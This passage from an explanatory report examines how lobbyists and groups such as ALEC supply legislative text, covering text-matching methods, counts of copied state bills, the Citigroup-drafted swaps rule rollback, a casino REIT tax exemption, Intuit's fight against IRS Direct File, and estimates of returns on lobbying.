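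The study has other limits, most of which Hertel-Fernandez discusses. ALEC compiled the scorecard, although he checked ten states and found nearly all the laws it claimed. He had only one year of data, and professional legislatures might have passed their ALEC bills earlier. The state totals for 1995 correlate, but not strongly, with ALEC's public totals for 2008 (0.21) and 2009 (0.43). ALEC may have put more effort into some states than others. With 49 states, he could control for only a few things at once. The data include no random changes in legislatures' resources, so the results are correlations.

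The study also had no comparison group, because Hertel-Fernandez found no organisation on the left that worked in the same way on a similar scale. An understaffed legislature might have passed a union's model bills just as readily if a union had supplied the trips and the research. The study therefore shows who benefited from weak legislatures in 1995, but not whether such legislatures favour business in particular.

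Legislators' own accounts make it more plausible that part-time legislatures use business groups' bills because they lack staff. Gene Whisnant, a part-time legislator in Oregon, called ALEC "a great resource". Between sessions his staff consisted of his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who came in three days a week. Professional legislatures are also open to business influence. Lynda Powell has argued that interest groups have more influence in them, because seats are worth more, campaigns cost more and donations matter more. Both could be right if free drafting has more influence in part-time legislatures and money has more influence in professional ones.

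### How researchers detect copied text

Internal scorecards rarely leak, and more than half of the states keep their bill-drafting files confidential, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Researchers therefore look for text reuse, which is wording that two bills share. Here are two invented clauses:

- Model bill: "A manufacturer shall report each fire to the department within ninety days."
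- State bill: "A manufacturer shall report each battery fire to the department within sixty days."

One method lines up the two texts word by word. Data Science for Social Good's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)* adds 2 for each matching word and subtracts 1 for each mismatch or gap. Eleven words match here, "battery" leaves a gap, and "ninety" doesn't match "sixty", so the score is 22 − 2 = 20. The developers found decent matches only at scores above 100, which require more than fifty matching words. A lower cutoff would catch more copied text but also more text that matches by coincidence.

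Hansen and colleagues used cosine similarity, which ignores word order and compares how often each word appears. If Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the number of times word i appears in the two texts, then

similarity = Σ AᵢBᵢ / (√Σ Aᵢ² × √Σ Bᵢ²)

Identical texts score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0. In the example, no clause repeats a word, so the similarity is 11 / (√12 × √13), or about 0.88.

A third method is to look for unbroken strings of words that two texts share. The journalists who made the largest count, in 2019, required at least one shared string of six words, after reducing each word to its root. The two clauses share no string longer than five words, so this test would not have matched them on their own.

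None of these methods can detect that the changed deadline matters more than the added word "battery". Oklahoma's "stand your ground" law on self-defence also scores 0.88 against the Florida law it resembles, even though Oklahoma added protection for people who use deadly force at work, a large legal change that altered little of the text.

Bills can also look alike because they share standard definitions, which the National Press Foundation's *How to Report on “Copycat Legislation,” from Abortion to Critical Race Theory* warns can be mistaken for copying. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation* examined more than 600 state bills on AI and found that copying between states was rare and mostly involved definitions. Still, text matching has passed some sensible tests. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) applied a text-matching program to 500,000 state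 bills and found that sponsors with similar ideologies wrote similar bills.

### How many copied bills become law?

In a count for Brookings, Molly Jackman searched bills from the 2011–2012 sessions for wording from the 169 ALEC model bills that a watchdog website considered the most significant. She found 132 bills with such wording in 34 states, of which 12 became law. The Center for Media and Democracy (2013), a critic of ALEC, counted many more such bills in 2013 alone.

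For their 2019 investigation, USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity collected more than 2,100 model bills from groups of all kinds, not just ALEC, and used a program to compare them with nearly a million bills from 2010 to 2018. At least 10,000 bills copied a model almost entirely, and more than 2,100 of those became law. The reporters left out about 10,000 other likely copies because less of the text matched. Democracy Forward (2025), an advocacy group, cites an analysis that gives totals for ALEC over roughly the same period.

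| Count | Period | Introduced | Became law | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALEC's own claim, quoted by Hertel-Fernandez | 2009 | 826 | 115 | 14% |
| Jackman | 2011–2012 | 132 | 12 | 9% |
| Center for Media and Democracy | 2013 | 466 | 84 | 18% |
| Analysis cited by Democracy Forward | 2010–2018 | about 2,900 | over 600 | about 21% |
| 2019 investigation, all groups | 2010–2018 | at least 10,000 | over 2,100 | about 21% |

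The totals vary so much because the researchers started from different lists and used different standards for a match. Jackman thought even 9 percent was strikingly high because Congress had passed less than 2 percent of its bills, but the right comparison is with other state bills. The states passed 29,000 laws in 2012, according to Nonprofit Quarterly (2013), and legislators introduce roughly 100,000 state bills a year. That suggests nearly 30 percent of state bills ordinarily pass, although the two figures come from different counts and many of the laws were probably routine. Nothing in these figures suggests that a model bill has a better chance of passing than any other bill.

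Copies of known models made up only about 1 percent of the bills in the 2019 investigation. Many models are also never introduced as bills. Medical Xpress (2016) describes a University of Michigan study that compared more than 1,800 models from lobbying groups with state bills and found matches for 360. The 1 percent figure is certainly an undercount, since many groups keep their models private and legislators can reword bills. Tommy Thompson, later governor of Wisconsin, recalled taking ideas home from ALEC meetings and disguising them "a little bit".

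A small share of bills can still matter a lot to the firms concerned. More than 4,000 of the copied bills benefited industry, and over 80 of those limited people's ability to sue companies. ALEC's Asbestos Transparency Act required people with an asbestos-related cancer to seek money from a compensation trust before suing a company. That could take months, and many of them didn't have that long to live. Legislators introduced the bill in at least 32 states, and it became law in 12.

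### Do weaker legislatures copy more?

Hansen and colleagues used nearly 400 bills to study twelve policies that spread between states from 1982 to 2014. They compared each state's law with the most similar law from an earlier adopter. Because states choose which policies to adopt, they first estimated how likely a state was to adopt a policy, and then how much it copied.

Less professional legislatures copied more. Predicted similarity was 20.7 points lower on a 100-point scale for California, the most professional legislature, than for New Hampshire, the least. The difference was 14 points when professionalism was measured with a different index. Staff budgets seemed to be the main reason, but that result was not statistically significant under a method with weaker assumptions, and Hansen and colleagues call it suggestive. Similarity was also about nine points higher for policies on which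 some group had circulated a model bill.

The study then separated the policies that had a model bill from those that didn't. Professionalism reduced copying by about the same amount in both groups. So legislatures with few resources seem to copy whatever is available, including one another's laws, and business groups benefit when they supply the text. The twelve policies weren't a random sample, but the study is probably the best support for the link between resources and copying.

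Copying legislation without checking the text can cause serious problems. Missouri's governor vetoed a bill that cited the wrong federal statute, an error legislators had copied from an ALEC model. Route Fifty's *The Problem With Copycat Legislation* (2022) reports that Jansa later found copying reduced the success of states' organ donor registration policies by about 12 percent.

### What does a match prove?

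When a state law matches an ALEC model, the state may have copied ALEC, or both may have copied another state. *ALEC & State Legislation* (Jackman, 2013) points out that ALEC took its "stand your ground" bill from Florida, its immigration bill from Arizona and its bill on disclosing fracking chemicals from Texas. States have always borrowed from each other, sometimes because a policy worked elsewhere and sometimes, according to *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (Karch, 2024), because they imitate one another whether it worked or not. Even in state constitutions, on average a fifth of the language came directly from another state's, according to *Constitutional Innovation and Imitation in the American States* (Engstrom, Pietryka and Scott). But a company can still have written a bill that comes through another state. Jackman also cites a New York Times report that ExxonMobil wrote ALEC's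 fracking bill, which let energy companies withhold the names of chemicals they considered trade secrets.

*Model Bills, State Imitation, and the Political Safeguards of Federalism* (Kroeger, Karch and Callaghan, 2022) compared more than 2,400 state bills with over 1,000 model bills and with legislation from other states. It found that legislators were more likely to write their own text or borrow from another state than to use a model bill. This is the most direct challenge to the idea that model bills dominate state lawmaking. However, all the bills in the study challenged national policies, and such fights tend to attract attention, so the finding might not hold for an obscure clause about liability. In earlier research summarised by LSE, Jansa and Kristin Garrett looked at two issues and found that states relied more on interest groups' models than on each other.

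Recent evidence on other subjects is also mixed. *Model Legislation and the Diffusion of LGBTQ Policies* (LaCombe, Audero and Spicka, 2025) studied bans on gender-affirming care and on conversion therapy, and found extensive borrowing from both interest groups and other states. States tended to borrow from states with similar politics and levels of professionalism, but this doesn't show whether weaker legislatures borrow more.

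Not all model bills come from business groups. The State Innovation Exchange writes them for the left, and the Council of State Governments has its own. Zimmerman describes in the *Yale Law Journal* how government officials also write model acts, either themselves or with bodies such as the Uniform Law Commission. Some copied bills required sex offenders to register or made it easier for soldiers to vote. But industry and conservative groups wrote most of the 10,000 copied bills found in the 2019 investigation, and an even larger share of those that became law.

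A bill can also pass in many states but have little effect. Cancer Treatment Centers of America, a for-profit hospital chain, approached the Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank, about giving dying patients access to unapproved drugs. The resulting "Right to Try" bill passed in 41 states, and Congress passed a version in 2018. But the Food and Drug Administration already approved more than 90 percent of requests for such drugs, and one medical ethicist had heard of only two patients who had used the new law.

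It is hard to know whether legislators would have wanted the same law anyway. Reporters interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills, and half knew they had sponsored a model bill. Twenty said they didn't know the source or claimed to have written at least part of the text. Almost all of them defended copying or had no opinion of it.

Legislators' involvement in bills written by business groups can vary widely, even when they back versions of the same bill. One such bill protected a packaging company, Crown Cork & Seal, from asbestos claims it took on in a 1960s merger. In Michigan, Senator Joe Haveman worked on a draft with a lobbyist and supported it because he thought it was fair, although the company wasn't from his state. In Pennsylvania, the bill was one of 72 copied bills that Representative Thomas Murt sponsored or co-sponsored. Members there often sign on after reading a short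 memo that needn't include the bill's text or identify who wrote it. When reporters told Murt what the bill did, he said he would never support limiting asbestos victims' ability to sue.

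## How did a draft from Citigroup become federal law?

In December 2014, Congress rolled back part of a banking law with language that Citigroup, one of the largest American banks, had helped to write. Congress has far more staff than most state legislatures, so it should depend less on text from outside. Reporters had obtained the bank's draft, which is unusual. Lobbyists don't have to disclose the text they offer to lawmakers, according to NHPR's *When Lobbyists Literally Write The Bill*, so the public sees it only if someone leaks it.

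### What Section 716 required

A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on a price, an interest rate or some other value. Suppose an airline agrees to pay a bank $3 a gallon for a million gallons of fuel and to receive the market price in return. If fuel rises to $4, the bank owes the airline $1 million, which covers the increase in the airline's fuel bill. If fuel falls to $2, the airline owes the bank $1 million. In a credit default swap, the buyer pays a regular premium and the seller pays out if a borrower defaults. The insurer AIG sold many of these swaps on bonds backed by mortgages, and the federal government had to rescue it in 2008.

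Congress responded to the financial crisis with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Under Section 716, banks that kept dealing in certain kinds of swaps would lose "federal assistance", which included deposit insurance and loans from the Federal Reserve. Banks don't want to lose either, so in practice they would have to move those swaps into a separate company without that backing, though it could have the same parent as the bank. People in the industry called this the swaps push-out rule.

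The rule was a compromise. The Congressional Record's *Swaps Regulatory Improvement Act* (2013) reproduces a floor debate in which Representative Collin Peterson recalled that the Senate had wanted banks to push out all their swaps, while the House bill had no such requirement. The final version let banks keep interest-rate and currency swaps, which were most of the business. Regulators gave banks two extra years to comply, until at least July 2015.

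### From a House committee to a spending bill

Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee first proposed abolishing the rule. They then decided this went too far and enlisted Citigroup to help draft a compromise that exempted more kinds of swap, according to a summary of New York Times reporting in Americans for Financial Reform's *AFR in the News* (2013). The committee approved a bill to loosen the rule, H.R. 1838, by voice vote on February 16, 2012. The bill's wording was very close to the eventual law's, according to Howard (2015), a letter from Citigroup's deputy general counsel to Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Elijah Cummings.

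That bill did not become law, and in March 2013 members introduced a new one, H.R. 992, with four Democrats and four Republicans as cosponsors. The Agriculture Committee approved it 31 to 14, and on May 7 the Financial Services Committee approved it 53 to 6. Later that month the Times reported, based on emails it had reviewed, that more than 70 of the bill's 85 lines reflected Citigroup's recommendations. Citigroup and other banks had prepared two crucial paragraphs, which the committee copied nearly word for word. Lawmakers had made two words plural, according to the Times passage quoted in MapLight's *House to Vote on Derivatives Bill That Was Written by Citigroup Lobbyists*.

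The line count is less informative than it sounds, because the text in the House Rules Committee's *H.R. 992, Swaps Regulatory Improvement Act* (2013) consists largely of definitions and small substitutions, such as "covered" for "insured", which gave American branches of foreign banks the same treatment as American banks. A bank could have got most of what it wanted by writing only the short clause that let banks deal in any swap "other than a structured finance swap".

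Representative Daniel Kildee, a Michigan Democrat, voted for the bill in committee. He said nobody had told him that Citigroup drafted so much of it, and he voted against it on the House floor. Mother Jones' *House Passes Bill Written by Citigroup Lobbyists* counted three committee Democrats who switched this way. The House still passed the bill on October 30, 2013, by 292 to 122, with 70 Democrats in favour.

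The Senate never voted on H.R. 992, and its own version of the bill never left the Banking Committee. In June 2014 the House Appropriations Committee added the text of H.R. 992 to a bill to fund financial agencies, which the House passed in July by 228 to 195. In December, negotiators put the text into a $1.1 trillion bill to fund the federal government. Senators Warren, a Democrat, and David Vitter, a Republican, tried and failed to remove it. President Obama signed the bill on December 16, although his administration had opposed H.R. 992 a year earlier.

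The swaps provision was attached to a spending bill that Congress could hardly refuse to pass, so a senator who disliked only that provision could defeat it at that stage only by holding up money for the whole government. The Systemic Risk Council, a group of former regulators, objected that changes to Dodd-Frank should pass on their own merits after committee review. But Section 716 had also become law as part of a much larger bill. Barney Frank, the House Democrat for whom the act is partly named, said he had never thought the section made much sense, but the bill needed sixty votes in the Senate.

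### What Congress repealed and what it kept

The 2014 law kept Section 716 but applied it to far fewer swaps, mainly those based on asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from a pool of loans such as mortgages.

| Type of swap | Original rule | After December 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Interest-rate, currency and precious-metal swaps | Bank may keep | Bank may keep |
| Swaps that hedge the bank's own risks | Bank may keep | Bank may keep |
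| Most swaps on shares and on other physical commodities | Push out | Bank may keep |
| Credit default swaps on ordinary debt, if no clearing house guarantees payment | Push out | Bank may keep |
| Swaps based on asset-backed securities | Mostly push out | Push out, unless used for hedging or approved by regulators as good enough credit |

GAO's *Financial Regulation* (2017), a study by Congress's audit agency, estimated that the original rule would have affected 11 American banks and up to $10.5 trillion of swaps. The amended rule affected four banks and about $265 billion. These are notional amounts, the sums used to calculate payments, and they are usually far larger than anything a bank could lose. GAO thought $10.5 trillion was probably too high, because it included hedges and older contracts that the original rule would not have covered. The two figures also aren't fully comparable,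 since the larger covers all the swaps on the banks' books on one day and the smaller covers new swaps over about fourteen months.

Even so, Congress removed most of what the rule would have done. The part it kept cost the banks little. Howard wrote that the market for swaps on asset-backed securities had been very small since the crisis and that Citigroup did no material amount of this business.

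### Did the banks' donations win the votes?

MapLight, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, found that Agriculture Committee members who voted for the bill had received an average of $8,726 from four big banks since 2009, compared with $1,179 for those who voted against it (*Top 4 Banks Contribute 7 Times as Much to Reps Voting Yes*, 2013). The comparison includes both parties, so it might only show that banks gave more to Republicans.

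MapLight's *Democrats Voting for Derivatives Bill Receive More Money From Citigroup* (2013) avoids that problem by looking only at House Democrats. In 2011 and 2012, those who later voted for H.R. 992 received 2.5 times as much money from banks and other interests that supported the bill as those who voted against it. They received eight times as much from Citigroup.

That doesn't show that money changed anyone's vote. Banks have reason to give to members who already agree with them or whose districts contain many financial firms, and these members might have voted yes without any donations. Jim Himes, a Democratic cosponsor, received $66,450 from Citigroup, more than any other House member, but he also represented a part of Connecticut where many investment firms have offices.

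House aides told the Times that vulnerable Democrats might as well vote for the bill and collect industry money for their campaigns, because Republicans could pass it without them. The hope of donations may have added Democratic votes, but the bill didn't need them to pass the House. The 222 Republicans who voted yes would have won even if all 70 Democrats who joined them had voted no.

### Citigroup's defence

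Howard described the process that changed Section 716 as "lengthy, transparent, robust and bipartisan". He contrasted it with the way Congress had adopted the section in 2010, at the last minute and with little debate.

His timeline supports much of this. House committees considered the change in three years, and many Democrats voted for it. But all the votes he lists took place in the House, and his only Senate entry before the final law is the introduction of the companion bill. He also cites the 2012 voice vote as proof of unanimous support, although a voice vote leaves no record of who opposed it. And he doesn't mention that Citigroup helped write the text, which was Kildee's complaint.

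Nick Allard, a longtime lobbyist, told NPR that a bill's source doesn't matter because the members who propose it are responsible for it and have to argue for it. Kildee replied that members might have looked at the language more closely if they had known its source. His own change of vote suggests that the source matters to at least some members.

Citigroup had a better case than one might expect from its role in the drafting. Howard argued that splitting a customer's swaps between two companies would increase risk. Suppose a customer owes its bank $100 on one swap and the bank owes the customer $80 on another. If both swaps are with the same bank, the debts offset and the bank can lose only $20 when the customer fails. If the second swap is with the bank's sister company, the bank can lose the full $100. Howard also argued that the rule would drive customers to foreign banks, and that Dodd-Frank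 already reduced the danger in other ways, such as by requiring more capital and collateral.

Some regulators had similar doubts. Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress in 2013 that it was "not evident why that makes the company as a whole safer". Howard also counted Paul Volcker, a former Fed chairman, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) among the critics of Section 716. But the FDIC's vice chairman, Tom Hoenig, defended the rule in December 2014, American Banker reported. He said it covered the riskiest swaps and that three banks held most of them. Sheila Bair, who had led the FDIC during the crisis, also opposed repeal.

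### The case against the change

Americans for Financial Reform (2013), a coalition that campaigns for stricter financial rules, objected that the bill would let some of the largest banks deal in swaps with public support. Depositors don't worry much about how an insured bank uses their money, so the bank can borrow from them cheaply, and the coalition saw no reason for the public to subsidise swaps dealing in this way. It pointed to JPMorgan's recent losses of more than $6 billion on derivatives in London. This example is weaker than it looks, because the bank had presented those trades as hedges, and Section 716 let banks keep swaps that hedged their own risks.

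The Treasury objected to the bill before the committee voted in May 2013. FedFin's *Despite Partisan Rhetoric, Bipartisan Votes Propel Limited Dodd-Frank Rewrite* reports that Treasury Secretary Jack Lew told Congress that the administration strongly opposed changes to Dodd-Frank. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2013) objected more narrowly that regulators should finish putting the swaps rules into effect before Congress changed them, and it did not threaten a veto.

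Supporters said the bill would help farmers, airlines and other businesses that use swaps, but the Commodity Markets Oversight Coalition (2013), whose members included farmers, airlines and trucking companies, called it harmful. Howard's claim that the rule would have hurt banks of all sizes is also only partly convincing. One smaller bank's parent told GAO it would probably have stopped dealing in swaps, but four banks held 94 percent of the swaps the original rule might have covered.

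### Was it capture?

Carpenter and Moss's three-part test first requires a defensible account of the public interest. Americans for Financial Reform offers one that is specific enough for critics to challenge: publicly insured deposits shouldn't finance risky swaps dealing.

In *The Swaps Pushout Rule*, Crawford and Karpoff challenge the claim that the rule would have prevented bailouts. If a giant banking group were failing, they argue, regulators would try to keep all its main companies running, because letting one collapse could start a panic. It would then make little difference which company held the swaps.

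They think the banks mainly wanted to hold less capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. In their example, a bank that sells $10 million of protection against a company's default needs up to $1.5 million of extra capital. The bank's affiliated securities dealer would need about the same at first under rules regulators had proposed. But if the company's credit got worse and the dealer had to post $1.44 million in collateral, it would need $2.94 million. Citigroup had another reason to keep swaps in its bank. Its securities dealer had a lower credit rating than the bank, which wasn't true of its four main rivals, and a lower rating usually means posting more collateral.

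The shift toward what the industry wanted is therefore well documented, but the harm to the public is not. If Crawford and Karpoff are right, the public lost some extra bank capital that the rule would have required as a side effect. They would rather have Congress or regulators raise capital requirements directly. GAO found that in 2016 the 11 banks had enough resources to support their risks from swaps. This also suggests that the harm was modest, although one calm year is little evidence of how the banks would fare in a crisis.

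Citigroup undoubtedly acted on purpose. The draft is strong evidence that the bank shaped the wording, but weaker evidence that it caused the rollback, since committee Republicans had wanted to abolish the whole rule before they asked for the bank's help. The record doesn't show whether Citigroup moderated the bill or saved it by attracting Democrats who probably wouldn't have supported a full repeal.

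Capture also requires a repeated pattern, and Section 716 is one section of one law. Congress did change other swaps rules in the same way, by including the changes in larger bills. In January 2015 it used a bill renewing a terrorism insurance programme to exempt many companies that hedge with swaps from collateral requirements, and the Congressional Research Service's *Derivatives* describes two more such changes. Neither GAO nor the Congressional Research Service identifies who drafted these provisions. The collateral exemption may have corrected a mistake, since regulators had found signs that Congress never meant to require collateral from such companies.

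## What are tax provisions written by lobbyists worth to firms?

Nobody knows how much Citigroup gained from the change to the swaps rule, but tax provisions are easier to value because Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimates how much revenue each one will raise or lose. Researchers can compare those estimates with what firms spent on lobbying, and some of the returns look enormous. If lobbying pays that well, it is odd that firms don't lobby far more.

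### Why tax law suits private drafting

Changing a few words of tax law can be worth a lot of money. One amendment in a tax bill printed by the U.S. Congress (2015) replaces "25 percent" with "20 percent" in a clause of the tax code. The Joint Committee on Taxation (2015) expected this change to raise $167 million over ten years. Someone reading only the amendment could not tell how it would raise the money, because the sentence it changes is in the tax code, not the bill.

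Taxpayers also have little reason to look. A provision that costs the Treasury $1 billion over ten years costs each of the roughly 150 million households that file tax returns about 67 cents a year. Olson's argument about large groups applies especially strongly here.

Obscure clauses can hurt rich industries too. In 2025 Congress limited the deduction for gambling losses to 90 percent, so a gambler who won $100,000 and lost $100,000 in a year would owe tax on $10,000 despite breaking even. The change is expected to raise more than $1.1 billion (CT Mirror, 2025). The clause was in the text that the Senate Finance Committee's chairman released on June 16, but the public noticed it only days before the bill passed, and some senators said they hadn't known about it. In December, executives from Caesars, Wynn and Circa were still asking Congress to restore the full deduction (Danzis, 2025, *Las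 Vegas Casino Heavyweights Implore Congress to Restore Gambling Loss Tax Deduction*).

### Fifty-four words for casinos and hotels

A real estate investment trust, or REIT, is a company that mostly owns property. It must pay out at least 90 percent of its profits to shareholders, and it can deduct those payments, so it owes little or no corporate tax, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Real Estate Investment Trusts (REITs) and the Foreign Investment in Real Property*. Suppose a casino company owns its buildings and makes a taxable profit of $100 million a year. At the 2015 corporate rate of 35 percent, it would owe $35 million. If it moved the buildings into a REIT that its shareholders also owned, and paid the REIT $40 million in rent, its taxable profit would fall to $60 million and its tax to $21 million. The shareholders would pay personal income tax on the $40 million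 when the REIT paid it out.

Companies could make this split, called a spinoff, without paying tax on the transfer. On December 7, 2015, Kevin Brady, who chaired the House tax committee, proposed ending that tax-free treatment for new REITs. His bill would have applied to any spinoff from that day on, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *Rep. Brady Introduces Two-Year Extenders Bill*. So it would have covered deals that companies had planned but not finished.

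A new version appeared on December 16 with 54 more words, which exempted any deal for which a company had requested an Internal Revenue Service (IRS) ruling by December 7 and was still awaiting an answer. The New York Times' *Hospitality and Gambling Interests Delay Closing of Billion-Dollar Tax Loophole* reported that lobbyists got the words added to a bill of more than 2,000 pages. Lobbyists also helped write them, according to a passage from the story quoted by Election Law Blog. Harry Reid of Nevada, the leading Senate Democrat, supported the change after casino executives appealed to him.

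The exemption named no company, but Cowan and DiNapoli of Reuters identified two that expected to benefit. Hilton planned to spin off hotels, and the bankrupt operating unit of Caesars planned to split into a casino operator and a REIT. TPG Capital was one of Caesars' owners, and the family of a TPG co-founder had given $1.2 million since 2014 to a campaign fund close to Reid. As with the banks' donations, this doesn't show that the donations secured the exemption, since Reid already had reason to help a large employer in his state.

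The Times valued the change at $1 billion in future taxes, but that figure is hard to check. The Joint Committee estimated that the restriction on spinoffs, including the exemption, would raise $1.9 billion over ten years, but it didn't estimate the exemption separately. Steptoe's *Changes Affecting REITs in Tax Extenders Legislation* puts the cost of all the law's REIT provisions together, including tax breaks for foreign investors, at about $1 billion. The public may have lost even less. *The End Is in Sight for REIT Spinoffs* (Sapirie, 2015) quotes law professor Bradley Borden, who calculated that spinoffs cost the government little because individuals pay ordinary income tax on REIT dividends.

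There was also a fair argument for the exemption. Companies had planned these deals under existing law, and a 2014 proposal to restrict spinoffs had spared some deals in progress too. Sapirie objected mainly to the speed, which left almost no time to debate even the restriction. Firms with tax lawyers on call needed only nine days to notice the threat and get it removed, but most members of Congress probably could not have worked out in that time who would benefit.

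### Keeping the IRS out of tax software

The tax software industry has spent more than twenty years trying to stop the IRS from offering its own free filing. ProPublica's *Inside TurboTax's 20-Year Fight to Stop Americans From Filing Their Taxes* traces the campaign up to 2019 using internal documents from Intuit, the maker of TurboTax.

In 2002 the Bush administration proposed a free way to file taxes online. Intuit's allies in Congress objected, and the IRS settled for a deal called Free File, in which software companies would offer free federal returns to 60 percent of taxpayers and the IRS promised not to compete with them. A smaller company, TaxAct, then used Free File to offer free returns to everyone, and Intuit wanted to limit such offers. The Justice Department warned that an agreement among the companies to set a limit would probably be illegal price fixing, but said the IRS could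 lawfully impose one. The IRS did so in 2005 by capping eligibility at an income of $50,000, which illustrates Stigler's point that industries want the state's power to coerce.

Intuit also worked on the text of statutes. In one internal document, it planned to "advance legislative language" that would deny the IRS money for a filing system. Within a few years, Congress passed a spending bill of about 3,000 pages, one sentence of which barred the use of funds to give anyone "a proposed final return or statement". Read literally, that sentence stopped the IRS from sending people completed returns to approve, but not from offering software.

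In 2019 Congress nearly made Free File permanent by law, but dropped the clause after ProPublica reported how the companies steered people who qualified for free filing into paying. ProPublica estimated that about 15 million TurboTax customers had paid when they could have filed free, which brought Intuit $1.5 billion in revenue. The 15 million figure may be high, because *Free File Case Study* (Moynihan, 2022) cites an inspector general's estimate of 14 million for the whole industry.

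The IRS gave up its promise not to compete at the end of 2019 and launched its own service, Direct File, in 2024. *GOP Moves to Kill Direct File Following Intuit's Lobbying Surge* (Shaw, 2025) reports that Intuit spent a record $3.72 million on lobbying that year. In May 2025 House Republicans put a section abolishing Direct File into their tax bill. Bloomberg Government's *Tax Prep, GOP-Aligned Groups Lobby to End IRS' Direct File* (2025) reports that the law passed in July instead gave the IRS $15 million to study a replacement involving private companies.

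The administration ended Direct File, the IRS's free tax filing service, without a law banning it. Moynihan writes in *Time to Resurrect Direct File?* (2026) that an official from the Department of Government Efficiency ordered the IRS to close it after meeting representatives of the tax software industry. The industry's two largest companies spent more than $7 million on lobbying that year. The 2026 filing season was the first without Direct File, which had reached 296,000 users, according to JBizNews' *How a free tax filing system from the government went from 296,000* (2026).

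An industry lobbyist quoted by NOTUS called Direct File "unnecessary, costly and unauthorized". Intuit has also argued that the agency that collects and audits taxes should not prepare returns. Moynihan, who interviewed about two dozen officials involved in the project, replies that Direct File was cheap to build, popular with its users and likely to save taxpayers billions. The conflict-of-interest argument is serious against returns the agency fills in, but weaker against optional software. It is hard to say how much the lobbying mattered in 2025, because Republicans had opposed Direct File from the start and might have closed it anyway.

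### The $220 figure

*Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) provides the best-known estimate of what lobbying earns. It examines a tax holiday in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004, which temporarily let multinational companies bring foreign profits home at a reduced rate. KALW (2012) reported that the rate fell from 35 percent to just over 5 percent, so a company that brought back $1 billion would save almost $300 million.

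The law was unusually easy to study because companies disclosed the holiday's effect in their audited accounts. Alexander and colleagues compared the tax saved by companies that had lobbied for the holiday with what they spent on lobbying. They found savings of more than $220 for every dollar spent, a return of 22,000 percent. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby* (2009), the drug company Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million on lobbying in 2003 and 2004 and saved more than $2 billion, or about $235 per dollar.

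Mazza told the newspaper that the estimate was, if anything, low, because the costs included all the companies' tax lobbying in the period and not just their lobbying for the holiday. He also said that nobody knew whether such a return was normal. There are good reasons to think it wasn't. The study looked at a campaign that succeeded, and companies that lobby for a tax break that never passes get no return. The calculation also attributes the whole saving to lobbying, although Congress might have passed some version of the holiday anyway. About 800 companies benefited, as Klein (2009) notes, and any one of them could have received the lower rate without lobbying if the others had won.

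The size of the saving is debatable, because at the time American companies could postpone US tax on most foreign profits by leaving them abroad. Without the holiday, many would have done that instead of paying 35 percent, so the gain was smaller than the difference between the two rates.

*Lobbying and Taxes* uses data on all US firms with public financial statements, so its result doesn't depend on one successful campaign. It finds that firms that spend more on lobbying pay lower effective tax rates the next year. For the average firm that lobbies, a 1 percent increase in spending was associated with a rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower. That estimate can't hold for larger increases, since a 20 percent increase would then cut the rate by 10 to 32 points. The direction of the result is more believable than its size, though firms with more tax to save may simply lobby more.

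### When is a provision worth pursuing?

The economist Karam Kang included failed proposals in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), which uses data on the energy legislation of the 2007–2008 Congress and the energy industry's lobbying. She estimated a model in which firms on both sides choose how much to spend to change a proposal's chance of passing. Lobbying had a very small effect on that chance, yet the average return was still more than 130 percent, though this is far below 22,000 percent.

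A small effect can pay because the prizes are large. Let V be the value of a provision to a firm, Δp the change in its probability of passing that the firm's lobbying brings about, and C the cost of trying. The firm gains on average if

V × Δp > C

Suppose an exemption is worth $50 million and a campaign for it costs $500,000. The campaign breaks even if it raises the chance of passage by one percentage point. If it raises the chance from 10 to 12 percent, the expected gain is $1 million, or $2 for each dollar spent, even though the exemption would fail 88 percent of the time. Someone who studied only the successful campaigns would calculate a return of $100 per dollar.

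The same arithmetic helps reconcile the two studies. At a return of $220 per dollar, lobbying for the tax holiday would have broken even if it raised the chance of passage by less than half a percentage point. Similarly, Intuit's $3.72 million of lobbying in 2024 would have paid for itself if it cut the risk of losing $1.5 billion in revenue by a quarter of a percentage point. The comparison is rough because revenue isn't profit and, according to Fortune (2023), federal law doesn't require companies to break down their lobbying costs by issue. But the threshold is so low that even an executive who was pessimistic about the lobbying would probably approve it.

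### Why don't firms spend more?

If political money earned anything like $220 per dollar, firms should keep spending until the return fell. Yet campaign spending in the 2000 federal elections came to only about $3 billion, when the government was spending nearly $2 trillion a year. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, found that most of the money came from individuals, who seemed to give for much the same reasons that people take part in politics in other ways. Only about one in four earlier studies supported the idea that donations buy legislators' votes. The paper concludes that firms give little because donations don't buy much.

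That answer fits donations better than lobbying, on which firms spend more. Even so, lobbying was only a $3 billion-a-year industry in 2009. Part of the explanation may be that the break-even rule applies to each extra dollar, whose return can differ greatly from the average. Once a firm has hired someone who knows the tax code and the committee staff, spending a second million dollars may hardly improve its chances. In 2015, the casinos and hotels needed 54 words, a bill that was about to pass and a powerful senator with a reason to help, and hiring more lobbyists would not have produced another such senator.

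Money is also a poor predictor of who wins. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, followed 98 issues that a random sample of Washington lobbyists had been working on. The side with more resources had only a slight advantage, and policy had not changed after four years on about 60 percent of the issues. Rich groups often faced other rich groups or had poorer ones as allies, and defenders of existing law had a large advantage. The casinos' trouble in restoring the gambling deduction fits this pattern.

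These findings don't show that industry has little influence. Existing law reflects earlier lobbying, and a firm that likes the law can win by keeping it in place, which is mostly what Intuit did for two decades. The sampling also favoured issues on which many lobbyists were active. The 98 issues were less likely to include obscure tax clauses with no organised opponent, where resources may count for more.

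The break-even rule implies that firms will seek many provisions they don't expect to get, and will seek more if cheaper drafting or anything else lowers the cost of trying.

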